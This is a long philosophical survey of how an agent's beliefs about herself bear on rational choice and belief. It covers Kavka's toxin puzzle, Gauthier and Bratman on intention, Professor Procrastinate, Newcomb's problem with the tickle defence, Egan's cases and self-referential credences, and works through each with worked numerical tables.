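The best credence is the highest one that doesn't lead her to borrow. When an agent can vary her investment smoothly, even a small bias changes what she does, but a little optimism still leaves her better off because small departures from the best choice barely reduce her payoff. Halving the bias halves the pleasure but cuts the damage to about a quarter. In Brunnermeier and Parker's portfolio example, investors accordingly overestimate their returns.

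Ann could not carry out this optimisation herself. To calculate W she would need to know that the true chance is 0.5, and she could hardly remain 0.8 confident if she knew that. Brunnermeier and Parker treat the choice as made once and for all. It can be read as a choice of her initial credences, which she then updates in the normal way. The model may predict people's biases well, but the beliefs in its rows aren't options for the person who has them.

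### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, gave a reason to doubt that intentions are easier to control than beliefs, even though people form intentions all day by deciding what to do. A billionaire shows Ann a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner she knows to be reliable will check whether she has that intention. If she does, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning, hours before she is due to drink, and she is free to change her mind once she has it.

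Suppose the million is worth 100 to Ann and the illness −5.

| | She drinks | She doesn't drink |
|---|---|---|
| She intended to at midnight | 95 | 100 |
| She didn't intend to | −5 | 0 |

Having the intention is worth 100 more to her in either column, and not drinking is worth 5 more in either row. She would like to end up in the top right-hand cell, where she intends to drink but doesn't. But if she plans to back out, she doesn't intend to drink. She knows at midnight that by the afternoon it will be settled whether she had the intention, and she will have no reason to drink. The contract also rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, or signing her fortune over to a political party she detests if she fails to drink.

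Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly voluntary. He takes them to be dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, so those reasons limit what Ann can intend, just as evidence limits what she can believe. She has a strong reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink, so on his view she can't form the intention at midnight simply by commanding herself to.

The puzzle still arises with an imperfect scanner. Wapner (2024) puts the accuracy of current lie detection at around 0.7 to 0.8 and lists four options for the person who receives the offer. The first is to intend to drink and truthfully say so. At an accuracy of 0.75, that option would bring in $750,000 on average, while falsely claiming the intention would bring in $250,000, so the intention is still worth $500,000. But if Kavka is right, intending to drink shouldn't be on the list of options.

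Kavka had discussed a similar problem in a 1978 paper on deterrence. A government may have an excellent reason to intend to retaliate, because the intention prevents attacks, but see no reason to retaliate if an attack comes. For Hieronymi, deterrence is an extrinsic reason for the intention. To intend to retaliate, the government must settle whether to retaliate, and the value of deterrence doesn't bear on that question. It could still use managerial control, for instance by rigging its bombs to explode on its own soil if it fails to launch them after an attack, which would give it a reason to launch them.

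### What blocks the intention

A reason for intending need not always be a reason for acting. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, collects cases in which people sensibly form an intention for the sake of having it. Someone torn between two holidays may pick one now to stop thinking about it and get some work done. In Hieronymi's own example, a boss cares only that an employee intends to finish a job by the end of the day, not about the job itself. The employee can decide to do the job in order to have the intention, because he takes pleasing the boss to be a reason for doing it.

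Alfred Mele's 1992 paper *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* contains a counterexample, which Rudy-Hiller retells, to the idea that an agent also needs some reason for an act in order to intend it. Ted is under a curse that makes him drink any vial of toxin he comes across, and he controls only whether he drinks it intentionally. His intentions also persist unless he finds a sufficient reason to give them up. The billionaire's offer gives Ted a reason to intend to drink. Tomorrow he will have no reason to drink, but no reason to drop the intention either, since he will drink the toxin anyway. So Ted can form the intention and win the million without having a reason to drink.

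Mele concludes that Ann fails because she is convinced that she won't even try to drink. Rudy-Hiller thinks this conviction has a deeper source. On this account, an agent can't intend to do something if she believes that, when the time comes, she will have no motive that could explain her doing it intentionally. A motive needn't be a good reason, so an agent can still have a weak-willed intention to do something she knows is foolish. On both explanations, what Ann can intend tonight depends on what she believes about tomorrow. Hedden's theory can accommodate this because it allows an agent's beliefs to determine which decisions she can make.

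### Gauthier's case for drinking

David Gauthier thinks Ann does have a reason to drink. In *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994), he approaches the puzzle through a story adapted from Hume. Two farmers would each do better if they harvested both crops together. The farmer whose crops ripen a week earlier is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by returning his neighbour's help. She is good at telling whether he is sincere. If he at each moment does what will be best for him from then on, he can't sincerely assure her that he will return her help, so both harvest alone.

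Gauthier's solution is to assess ways of deliberating by all their effects, including the assurances they make possible. When an earlier commitment rules out some of an agent's current options, she should compare how her life will go if she keeps it with how it would have gone if she had never committed herself. She should keep the commitment if doing so is at least as good, and otherwise do whatever is now best. For Ann the comparison is between 95 and 0, so once she has formed the intention to drink, she should drink. Because she knows this at midnight, she can form the intention.

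Gauthier suggests that anyone who finds this mad consider another way Ann could win the money. She would surely agree to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin, if the billionaire accepted that as evidence of her intention. Making up her mind to drink would win her the same money without the uncomfortable night. Opponents can agree that making up her mind would be worth it and still deny that drinking is rational. Gauthier replies that, on their view, a rational person would have to get around her own rationality to win the money.

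The same test gives a different answer for threats. In another of Gauthier's stories, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane, and one proposes to stop. The other could threaten to abandon the lane too. Suppose sharing the work is worth 10 to her, maintaining the lane alone 6, and letting it fall apart 0. If the threat has an 80% chance of working, making it is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is better than 6. But if the threat fails, carrying it out brings her 0, and she would have had 6 without it. So she should back down, and knowing this in advance, she can't sincerely make the threat. Gauthier defended deterrence in earlier papers but withdraws that defence here.

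Gauthier thinks carrying out a threat can be rational in more cases if the threat belongs to a policy. Suppose a firm's policy of punishing price-cutters has deterred nine competitors, at a gain of 4 each, and punishing a tenth would cost it 6. After punishing the tenth, the firm would still be 30 better off than it would have been without the policy, so on his view it should punish. But no policy could justify a threat that would cost more to carry out than the policy ever gained. Gauthier calls such threats apocalyptic and concludes that a rational agent can't sincerely make them.

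Some assurances that look worth giving also fail his test. Suppose the neighbour gets 9 by working alone. If she helps him, she gets 10 if he returns the help and 0 if he doesn't. He gets 5 without her help. If she helps and he reciprocates, he has an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting 0, and he will know which before he has to act. The deal is worth 6.4 to him on average. But if he is unlucky, keeping his word leaves him with less than the 5 he would have had without giving it, so he should break it. She can foresee this and expects only 0.8 × 10 = 8 from helping, which is less than 9, so she refuses. A general policy of keeping risky assurances might make the deal possible, but only if the policy left him better off overall.

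Gauthier's own account therefore implies that a rational agent will sometimes lose out because of what she can't sincerely intend. He admits that no way of deriving reasons from an agent's aims will look best from every point in time. This weakens his complaint against the ordinary view, on which rational people lose out in the same way, only more often. Ann can also fairly ask why, at the moment of drinking, it should matter how she would have fared without the commitment, since she already has the money and nothing she does that afternoon will return her to 0.

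### Resolution and regret

Edward McClennen defended a related view in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will prefer at each later stage and adopts only plans she will still want to carry out. A resolute chooser picks the plan that is best when judged at the start and carries it out because she resolved to, even where she would otherwise have preferred to stop. If Ann is sophisticated, she turns down the billionaire's offer and ends up with 0, whereas if she is resolute, she intends to drink, drinks, and ends up with 95.

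In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), Bratman looks for a position between these two. He starts from the idea that people make partial plans in advance and fill them in later, which lets them organise their own lives and coordinate with others. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he holds that intentions resist reconsideration partly because people have limited time and attention and benefit from habits of leaving settled questions alone. But even if such a habit is useful in general, an agent isn't obliged to follow a plan that she can plainly see is pointless.

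Suppose Ann decides at noon to have only one glass of wine with dinner. At dinner she would rather have a second, but if she has it, she will wish tomorrow morning that she had stopped at one. As Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman thinks that in cases of temptation like this one, a person should keep to her intention even though she now ranks the alternative higher, and that sophistication can't account for this. He thinks resolution goes too far the other way, and stops people from changing course when they should.

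Bratman adds a test of regret, on which Ann has a reason to stop at one glass if she would later be glad to have kept to her plan and sorry to have abandoned it. Drinking the toxin fails this test, because the next day she would have the money whether or not she drank it, and she would not be glad to have made herself ill. Bratman also holds that she can't rationally form an intention by deliberating unless she expects that carrying it out will be rational. So she can't rationally form the intention to drink, and she doesn't get the million. Rudy-Hiller doubts the principle about forming intentions because Ted seems to form his intention rationally even though carrying it out may not be rational.

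Bratman's view fits ordinary judgments about the wine and the toxin better than either rival because it takes Ann's later attitudes into account. But those attitudes have to be predictable, so she can base her resolution at noon on how she will feel tomorrow morning only if she can already treat that feeling as a fact.

### Professor Procrastinate

An agent's predictions about herself can also concern what she will do. Hedden's procrastinating professor is a version of Professor Procrastinate, from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). He is the best person to review a certain book, but knows that if he accepts, he will never write the review. Suppose the outcomes have these values:

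| Course of action | Value |
|---|---|
| Accept and write | 10 |
| Decline, so that someone less expert writes it | 6 |
| Accept and don't write | 0 |

Possibilists say that he should accept, because the best course of action he could follow over time begins with accepting. Actualists say that he should decline, because they compare what would actually happen if he accepted, which is worth 0, with what would happen if he declined, which is worth 6. If he gives himself a 30% chance of writing the review, accepting has an expected value of 3. Accepting is the better choice only if he is more than 60% confident that he would write it.

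The possibilist puts the writing in the rows of the table, as part of what the professor is now choosing. The actualist puts it in the columns, with states of the world such as the weather. Levi's rule also puts it there, because the writing is a later choice.

Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they agree that the professor ought to accept and write, because things would go best if he did both. They also hold that he ought not to accept. This looks like a contradiction, but they reply that the two verdicts are based on different sets of alternatives. Even so, the professor can't accept and write without accepting, which they say he ought not to do.

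Each view has a more serious problem. Possibilism tells the professor to accept, but a colleague who knew him well would hardly advise that, because the review would then never appear. Actualism can let an agent's bad character excuse what he does. Suppose that if the professor declined, he would also send the editor an abusive letter, which he could easily refrain from doing, and that this would lower the value of declining to −4. Accepting and not writing is still worth 0, so actualism now implies that his own spite makes it right for him to accept and waste the editor's time.

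### What he can secure now

Portmore, in *What Are Our Options?*, proposes that an agent's options at a given time are the actions that are then "scrupulously securable" by her. Roughly, she can secure an action if she could now form an intention that would lead her to perform it. "Scrupulously" adds the condition that her other attitudes be ones she can have now and that would be permissible for her to have. An objectionable attitude that she could drop therefore doesn't reduce her options.

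The professor's case then divides into two, depending on why he would fail to write.

| | Possibilist | Actualist | Portmore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resolution he could make now would last | Accept | Decline | Decline |
| A firm resolution would last, but he isn't going to make one | Accept | Decline | Accept |

In the second case his failure depends on what he does with his mind today, and he can't use it as an excuse. Portmore's account also covers the letter. If the professor can get over his spite now, he can secure a polite refusal, which is better than accepting and not writing.

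The first case is harder. The professor could sit down and write on any day of the coming month, and he would deserve criticism for not doing so. Portmore nevertheless treats those failures as fixed facts in today's decision, because nothing the professor can intend today would prevent them. A possibilist will say that this still excuses him too easily. But telling him to accept would require him to rely on a later self whom he can't control, and the editor would suffer when he failed to write. Portmore's answer seems better for someone deciding what to do today, and it allows us to blame the professor later.

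He may not know which case he is in. If a firm resolution would have a 50% chance of lasting, accepting is worth 5, so he should decline. If the chance would be 70%, accepting is worth 7, so he should accept. His record of past resolutions is evidence of how likely this one is to last, just as it was for the woman thinking of training for a marathon.

The professor can easily resolve to write, but he may not keep that resolution through the month. Ann has trouble at an earlier stage, because she can swallow the toxin tomorrow but can't form the intention tonight. If Kavka is right about her, she also can't ensure that she drinks it as the billionaire wants.

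## Whether knowing one's own attitudes settles Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969, the money depends on a prediction of Ann's choice rather than on a scan of her mind for an intention, as in the toxin puzzle. Ann is on a game show, facing a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box. She can take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor forecast her choice. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that she would take only that box, and nothing if the predictor forecast that she would take both. Ann is 99% confident that the forecast was right, whichever choice she makes, and she knows that she can't now change what is in the opaque box.

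The predictor presumably relied on something about Ann's mind, and Ann has access to her mind too. Some philosophers have argued that this self-knowledge resolves the problem, but they disagree about whether she should then take one box or both.

### One box or two

| | The opaque box is full | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

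Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, counts each dollar as one unit of utility. Evidential decision theory then gives taking one box a value of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 and taking both a value of 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000, so on this theory Ann should take one. With these prizes, taking one box would still have the higher value at any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

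The argument for taking both boxes is that this dominates taking one. The money is already there or it isn't, and in either case Ann gets $1,000 more by taking both. Taking both is also better under causal decision theory. If p is her credence that the opaque box is full, one box is worth 1,000,000p and both are worth 1,000,000p + 1,000. Kment also describes a related argument. If Ann could see into the opaque box, she would take both boxes whatever she saw. She knows this without looking, so it seems she should defer to the choice she would make if she were better informed.

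### The tickle defence

Some defenders of Jeffrey's theory tried to show that it also recommends taking both boxes, at least for someone who knows her own attitudes. The idea is easiest to see in the smoking case, where a gene causes both cancer and a taste for cigarettes. Suppose the gene works by producing an urge to smoke, and that 1,600 people divide as follows.

| | People | People with the gene | Share with the gene |
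|---|---|---|---|
| Urge, and they smoke | 700 | 630 | 0.9 |
| Urge, but they don't smoke | 100 | 90 | 0.9 |
| No urge, but they smoke | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| No urge, and they don't smoke | 700 | 70 | 0.1 |

Of the 800 smokers, 640 have the gene, so the probability of the gene given smoking is 0.8. Of the 800 non-smokers, 160 have it, so the probability given not smoking is 0.2. Suppose that everyone with the gene gets cancer and nobody else does, and that smoking is worth 1 and cancer −10. Then, under evidential decision theory, the agent should not smoke, as before.

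But suppose Ann notices that she has the urge. The probability that she has the gene is now 0.9 whether or not she smokes. Smoking is worth 1 − 9 = −8 and abstaining −9, so smoking is the better choice under both evidential and causal decision theory. If she notices that she has no urge, smoking is again better by 1. The urge screens off the gene from the act, so once she knows whether she has the urge, her act gives her no further information about the gene.

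Philosophers call a felt sign like this a tickle. Newcomb's problem doesn't mention one, but Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a rational agent always has a substitute. As Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains, Eells supposed that some common cause lies behind both the prediction and the choice. If Ann is rational, that cause can affect her choice only through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows what these are, her choice tells her nothing more about the prediction, and she should take both boxes. Eells called this knowledge of her own attitudes a "metatickle". Jeffrey gave a similar argument without the common cause, using the beliefs and desires an agent has at the end of deliberation. (Aumann's reply to the worry that players treat their own choices as clues has the same form.)

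David Lewis accepted that the defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who can't quite tell how strong their desires are, or whose choices have other influences. Huttegger replies that people may fail to meet the requirements of any theory. Causal decision theory, for example, requires an agent to weigh all the relevant causal hypotheses. Huttegger thinks we should compare the two theories by how they would guide an agent who can follow them.

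### Deliberation that gets stuck

Even for such an agent, the defence doesn't explain how she comes to know her final attitudes. As Ann thinks, she may notice that she is leaning towards taking one box. This is evidence that the opaque box is full, and it may change which choice looks better and so which way she leans. Brian Skyrms modelled this feedback in the 1980s. In his model, unlike in Levi's theory, Ann has a credence x that she will take both boxes. She raises x when taking both has the higher evidential value and lowers it when taking one does.

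Let g be the difference between her credence that the opaque box is full if she takes one box and her credence that it is full if she takes both. The evidential value of one box minus that of both is then

1,000,000 × g − 1,000

so one box looks better whenever g is above 0.001. With a 99% predictor, g starts at 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If thinking never changes g, Ann will move steadily towards one box.

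Eells and Jeffrey expected g to shrink as Ann learned about her attitudes. Skyrms represented this by letting g fall smoothly to zero as she becomes certain of either choice. Suppose g = 3.92x(1 − x), which is 0.98 when x is 1/2. If Ann starts there, she moves towards one box until x is about 1 in 3,900, where g reaches 0.001 and the choices look equally good. If x fell any further, taking both would look better and she would move back. So she stays there, almost sure that she will take one box but with what Skyrms called "nagging Eellsian doubts". She would end up certain of taking both only if she started out more than about 99.97% confident that she would.

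An agent's knowledge of her own attitudes need not make evidential and causal decision theory agree. When her deliberation comes to rest, evidential decision theory ranks the two choices equally, while causal decision theory still rules out taking one box. Eells answered that an agent who feels some urgency to decide will not stay undecided. Huttegger objects that this makes the advice depend on her impatience, which isn't part of her preferences about the outcomes, and so amounts to a new decision theory.

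Huttegger changes a different assumption. In Skyrms's model, Ann stops thinking once the choices look equally good, even though her choice would still tell her something about the box. Huttegger sees no reason for her to stop while she could learn more. In the revised model, g keeps shrinking as she reflects, whatever she is inclined to do. Suppose each round of reflection halves it. After nine rounds g is about 0.0019, and Ann is still leaning further towards taking one box. After ten it is about 0.00096, and from then on taking both boxes looks better, so she ends up certain that she will take both. Huttegger shows that this happens in any model with these general features, so the result doesn't depend on g halving each round.

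But this depends on reflection removing almost all of the link. With these prizes, g must fall from 0.98 to below 0.001 for taking both boxes to be better. If the predictor had used something Ann couldn't discover by thinking, and this kept g at 0.01, taking one box would still be better by 9,000.

### Agents who don't know all their reasons

Huttegger allows for this exception. Huttegger says an agent acts with "integrity" if her choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she accepts. If Ann instead thinks that hidden factors influence her, and that the predictor knows more than she does about how she decides, she doesn't expect to be fully effective as an agent. Even after reflection, she may treat her choice as evidence about what is in the box, and evidential decision theory may still tell her to take one box. Huttegger doesn't find this belief about herself obviously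 irrational, but thinks it leaves her partly looking at herself as an observer would.

Ann can't tell from the predictor's record alone whether she is in this position. She would need to compare players who finished deliberating with the same attitudes but chose differently, and see whether their boxes differed. In the smoking example, the 100 people who had the urge but didn't smoke made this comparison possible. But if players' attitudes completely determine their choices, there are no such players. The same difficulty arises in Huttegger's model when Ann is certain of her choice, because ordinary probability theory doesn't define a credence given an option with zero probability. Huttegger fills the gap by considering cases where she is almost certain.

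Other proposals reach independence without introspection. Frank Ramsey held that a person's present volition is irrelevant for her to any past event, though it may be evidence about the past for other people or for her later self. This would cover every Newcomb problem with a past prediction, whether or not she knows her attitudes. *Egan and Agents* proposes a test for cases in which evidential decision theory would mislead the agent. In those cases, she calculates with fictional conditional credences that she sets equal to each other. Taking both boxes then comes out better by $1,000, but the test must first show that the evidence is misleading, which people who take one box deny.

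### Spohn's two graphs

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, also includes Ann's attitudes in the model, but concludes that she should take one box. He had defended taking both boxes since 1976. People who take one box usually leave with a million, and he had accepted the standard explanation that the predictor rewards irrationality, but he came to find it self-pitying and wrong.

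His argument uses graphs in which an arrow from one item to another means that the first directly influences the second. The graphs include the prediction, the act, the money and Ann's decision situation, which consists of her decision and the beliefs and desires that lead to it.

In the graph Spohn attributes to Eells, an unknown earlier factor has arrows to the prediction and to Ann's decision situation. Her decision situation has an arrow to her act, and the prediction and the act both have arrows to the money. Ann's decision does not influence the prediction, and knowing her decision situation screens off her act from the unknown factor, so she should take both boxes.

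Spohn's own graph has no unknown factor. Arrows run from the decision situation to the prediction and to the act, and the arrows from there to the money are unchanged. Ann's decision is now a cause of the prediction. If the predictor detects it with 99% accuracy, deciding on one box is worth 990,000 and deciding on both is worth 11,000. These are the evidential figures, but here they measure what her decision brings about. A causal decision theorist should therefore decide on one box and carry out the decision.

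Spohn supports this with a version of the smoking case in which the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking. He thinks a person should then neither have the desire nor smoke. But this treats whether to have the desire and whether to smoke as one question. The side effect is a reason to avoid the desire, or to get rid of it if it keeps doing harm, but refusing a cigarette can't undo damage the desire has already done.

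Spohn also has to explain how this fits the usual graph of Newcomb's problem, which contains the act, the prediction and the money but no decision. When a graph leaves out a common cause, it needs a new arrow between the effects to represent the link between them. This arrow would normally run from the earlier effect to the later one, here from the prediction to the act. But causal decision theorists who use such graphs delete every arrow into an act, because the agent sets the act herself. Deleting this arrow would remove the link, so Spohn points it from the act to the prediction instead. He stresses that it represents only the omitted common cause, not backwards causation.

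A causal theorist can object that the deletion was meant to remove this kind of link, since Ann can't use it to affect the prediction. Spohn's answer relies on the fuller graph, in which Ann settles her decision and the decision influences the prediction. The dispute therefore depends on whether Ann decides before the predictor makes the prediction.

In the usual story, the agent first hears about the boxes when she is standing in front of them. Spohn suggests that she may nevertheless have been committed to one box all along, and that deliberating reveals the commitment. People have many beliefs they have never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. He admits this may be the weak part of his account. His treatment of the toxin puzzle avoids the problem because the billionaire explicitly asks for a decision before midnight.

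This step should be rejected if Ann is choosing now, because discovering that she was committed yesterday differs from deciding today. If she finds that she was committed to one box, the million is probably there already, and taking both would add $1,000. If she was committed to both, it is too late for a change in her to affect the prediction. Spohn replies that being decided includes refusing to reconsider. But if Ann can't reconsider, she has nothing left to choose, and if she can, her present decision comes after the prediction. Causal decision theorists can agree that anyone who decides before the forecast should decide on one box, because that decision helps to put the money there.

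Viger, Hoefer and Viger defend taking one box by comparing a decision to a golf swing. A good swing includes a follow-through after the ball has left, and they think a rational decision is likewise part of an extended process that must cohere with the rest of the agent's psychology. This coherence links her choice to the prediction through a common cause. The comparison shows why a golfer shouldn't plan to stop at impact, but if she did stop just after it, the ball's flight would be the same. Similarly, even if Ann couldn't have had the right psychology yesterday while planning to take both boxes, it doesn't follow that she has a reason to leave $1,000 behind today.

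Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed in 1994 that evidential and causal theorists differ about the facts, not about how to choose. As Stern's *Decision and Intervention* describes their suggestion, causal theorists regard a decision as an intervention, which sets the act independently of its usual causes, while evidential theorists don't. Treating Ann's choice as an intervention would normally make it independent of yesterday's prediction, but Stern points out in *The Chances of Choices* that it need not if she has evidence about something causally downstream of her choice. Suppose a trustworthy friend from the future tells her that she will leave with either exactly $1,000 or exactly $1,000,000. Even if her choice is an intervention, she can now infer that the opaque box is empty if she takes both boxes and full if she takes only that box.

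### A past that settles the act

If an agent's attitudes and circumstances completely determine what she will do, only one option is consistent with a full description of the facts before her choice. Arif Ahmed devised a bet to show the difficulty this creates for causal decision theory. In the version Kment discusses, the agent, Ann, is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does.

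| | The past and the laws determine that she keeps her arm down | They don't |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

Under standard causal decision theory, Ann should raise her arm, because she can't influence the past or the laws and raising it pays $9 more in both columns. Yet she knows she would lose $1 by raising it, because doing so would show that the right-hand column was true. If she keeps it down, she is sure to gain $1. The other two cells, in which she would win or lose $10, can't occur.

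Kment agrees with Ahmed that Ann should keep her arm down. On Kment's account, she should evaluate each option assuming that it is compatible with the facts her decision doesn't affect. She should follow evidential decision theory if she thinks those facts settle what she will do, and causal decision theory if she thinks they don't. If she is unsure, she should use a weighted average of the two evaluations.

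Eells's tickle defence used the influence of beliefs and desires on choice to argue for taking both boxes. But if Ann were certain that her beliefs and desires, together with other prior facts, settled her choice, she should take only one box on Kment's account. Kment accepts that this requires restricting the dominance principle behind the usual argument for taking both.

### Choices that are evidence against themselves

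In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes whatever Ann thinks she will do. In 2007, Andy Egan published cases in which the theory's ranking of the options depends on the agent's credence about her own act. In the Psychopath Button, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

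Suppose survival in a world without psychopaths is worth 10 to Paul, death is worth −90, and leaving the button alone is worth 0. If his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05, pressing has a causal expected utility of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, which is better than the 0 for not pressing. But if he decides to press and his credence rises to 0.95, the causal expected utility of pressing falls to 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 90 = −85. Egan concluded that causal decision theory gives the wrong advice, because it tells Paul to do something that will almost certainly kill him.

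Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, answers Egan using Murder Lesion, another of Egan's cases. Someone has a gun aimed at King Alfred. Killing him is worth 10 to her, shooting and missing −10, and not shooting 0. A brain lesion makes people's hands tremble, so those who have it will miss if they shoot, but it also gives 70% of them the nerve to shoot. Only 10% of people without the lesion shoot, and they always hit. Her credence that she has the lesion is 0.3.

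Shooting is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If she decides to shoot, her credence in the lesion rises to 0.75 and the value of shooting falls to −5. If she decides not to, her credence in the lesion falls to 0.125 and the value of shooting rises to 7.5. Whichever she decides, the other option then looks better, so neither option is ratifiable.

Joyce argues that causal decision theory is a way for the agent to evaluate acts by her current beliefs, and doesn't require her to act on every such evaluation. Before acting, she should take into account all her available evidence about what her acts would cause. She should also be able to believe that she will do what she ranks highest. Her initial preference for shooting meets neither condition. That preference is evidence that she will shoot, and hence that she has the lesion, but her initial credence of 0.28 that she will shoot doesn't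 reflect this evidence.

As she takes this evidence into account, she becomes more confident that she will shoot and that she has the lesion, until her credence in the lesion reaches 0.5, at which point shooting and not shooting are equally good. How confident she then is that she will shoot depends on what she holds fixed.

| | At the start | Holding fixed what her act shows about the lesion | Holding fixed how the lesion affects acts |
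|---|---|---|---|
| Credence that she will shoot | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Credence in the lesion | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Credence in the lesion if she shoots | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Credence that she will shoot if she has no lesion | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Value of shooting | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, she thinks that because she is more inclined to shoot than most people, she is more likely to shoot whether or not she has the lesion. In the last column, she accepts that her chance of shooting without the lesion is still 10%, like anyone else's. Joyce thinks the last column fits the story better, but doesn't claim a decisive argument for it.

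On either method, Joyce concludes that the agent may shoot or refrain, so Egan is wrong both that causal decision theory requires her to shoot and that she must not. The probabilities she assigns to her acts help determine what she should believe about their effects, a role they lacked in Savage's theory, but they aren't a reason for either act. Tossing a coin to decide wouldn't help at the start. The coin is unrelated to the lesion, so her credence in the lesion would still be 0.3, and shooting would look better than tossing the coin.

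Once she chooses, however, the two acts are no longer tied. If she shoots, her credence in the lesion rises to 0.875 on Joyce's preferred method, and shooting is then worth −7.5. If she refrains, her credence falls to 0.25, and shooting would have been worth 5. She can therefore foresee regretting either choice. Arntzenius (2007) argues in *No Regrets* that if someone is rational, she can't predict that she will come to regret what she decides. Joyce's position allows it, because choosing between equally ranked acts need not express a judgment that one is better.

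Others defend causal decision theory by questioning whether Egan's cases are a separate problem. *Smokers and psychos* argues that if the theory is right about Newcomb's problem, it is right about these cases too. *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* argues that Egan's verdict and the theory's apply to different descriptions of the situation. But the paper accepts that the theory can recommend an act that looks worse once the agent has decided on it. This is a problem if deciding means forming an intention, because Paul can't keep an intention to press the button if forming it convinces him that pressing would kill him.

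## Beliefs that change the facts they are about

A belief can undermine itself, as Paul's intention to press the button does, if the fact it concerns depends on the belief. In the cases of Bob at the chasm and Alice awaiting promotion, at least one credence matches the chance it produces, but in other cases none does.

### A sentence that no credence fits

Consider the following sentence, L:

Ann's credence in L is below 1/2.

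Let L be the proposition that Ann's credence in L is below 1/2. If her credence is 0.3, then L is true and she should have been certain of it. But if she is certain of L, it is false, and her credence should have been 0, which would make L true again. No credence is correct, because every credence below 1/2 makes L true and every other credence makes it false. L is a relative of the liar paradox, "this sentence is false".

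Ordinary situations can have the same structure. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, changes Alice's case so that her boss will promote her if and only if her credence that he will do so is below 1/2. Banning self-referential sentences from a formal language wouldn't help Alice, and Campbell-Moore argues that the ban would also stop the language from expressing many ordinary claims about probability.

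Michael Caie used such sentences in 2013 to argue that a rational person's credences can break the laws of probability. One of his two arguments concerns self-knowledge. Suppose Ann obeys the laws and is always certain what her own credences are. If her credence in L is below 1/2, she is certain that it is. L is the claim that her credence in L is below 1/2, so her credence in L must be 1. If her credence is 1/2 or more, she is certain that L is false, so her credence must be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so nobody can obey the laws and always be certain of her own credences.

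Caie's other argument scores each pair of credences by how accurate it would be if Ann had it.

| Credence in L | Credence in not-L | L is | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | true | 0.72 |
| 0.49 | 0 | true | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | false | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | false | 0.25 |

The last pair has the lowest penalty of any pair, although its credences add up to 1.5. The best Ann can do within the laws of probability is 0.5 and 0.5, which has twice the penalty.

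Campbell-Moore replies by applying the same standard to other sentences, such as one that is true exactly if Ann's credence in it is at most 1/2. Her most accurate credence is then 1/2, which makes the sentence true. But the sentence means that her credence is at most 1/2, so she is only 50% confident of something true about herself. Caie first argued for giving up the laws of probability to preserve self-knowledge, but his second argument therefore requires her to give up self-knowledge as well.

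Another sentence is true if and only if her credence in it is above −1/4 and below 1/2. Unless we rule out negative credences in advance, her best credence in it is −1/4, with a penalty of 0.0625. The standard can also recommend a credence of 1/2 in L and 0 in a sentence that is obviously equivalent to L.

The recommendations also depend on the measure of accuracy. Suppose a sentence is true if Ann's credence in it is at most 0.5, or if that credence is at most 0.6 and her credence in its negation is at least 0.2. Credences of 0.6 in the sentence and 0.2 in its negation have a Brier penalty of 0.20, which is better than the 0.25 for credences of 0.5 and 0. If accuracy is measured by plain distance from the truth, credences of 0.5 and 0 are better, with a total distance of 0.5 rather than 0.6. Someone could accept all these results, but they make accuracy a much weaker foundation for the usual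 norms of belief.

Whatever Ann's credence in L, a bookmaker who knows it can take at least 50 cents from her with a ticket that pays a dollar if L is true. If her credence is 0.3, she will sell the ticket for 30 cents, but L is then true, so she loses 70 cents. If it is 0.6, she will buy the ticket for 60 cents and lose all of it, because L is then false. Campbell-Moore concludes that Ann shouldn't bet at odds that match her credences. Rabinowicz reached a similar conclusion about bets on one's own choice.

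Campbell-Moore agrees with Konek and Levinstein that we should evaluate the state of having a credence, not the act of adopting it. For an agent who knows her own credences, this means asking which credences would best fit the facts her own credences produce. If Ann's credence in L is 1/3, L is true, so a credence of 1 would fit best. Once her credence is 1, L is false, so 0 would fit best. She goes back and forth without reaching a credence she can endorse.

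Under the ordinary calculation of expected accuracy, Ann could keep her credences of 1/3 in L and 2/3 in not-L. Campbell-Moore objects that this calculation leaves out whether an agent is right about her own mind. For example, Sophie is certain that a coin landed tails and certain that her own credence in heads is 1. Her credences obey the laws of probability, so she expects no others to be more accurate, but she is wrong about her credence in heads, which is actually 0.

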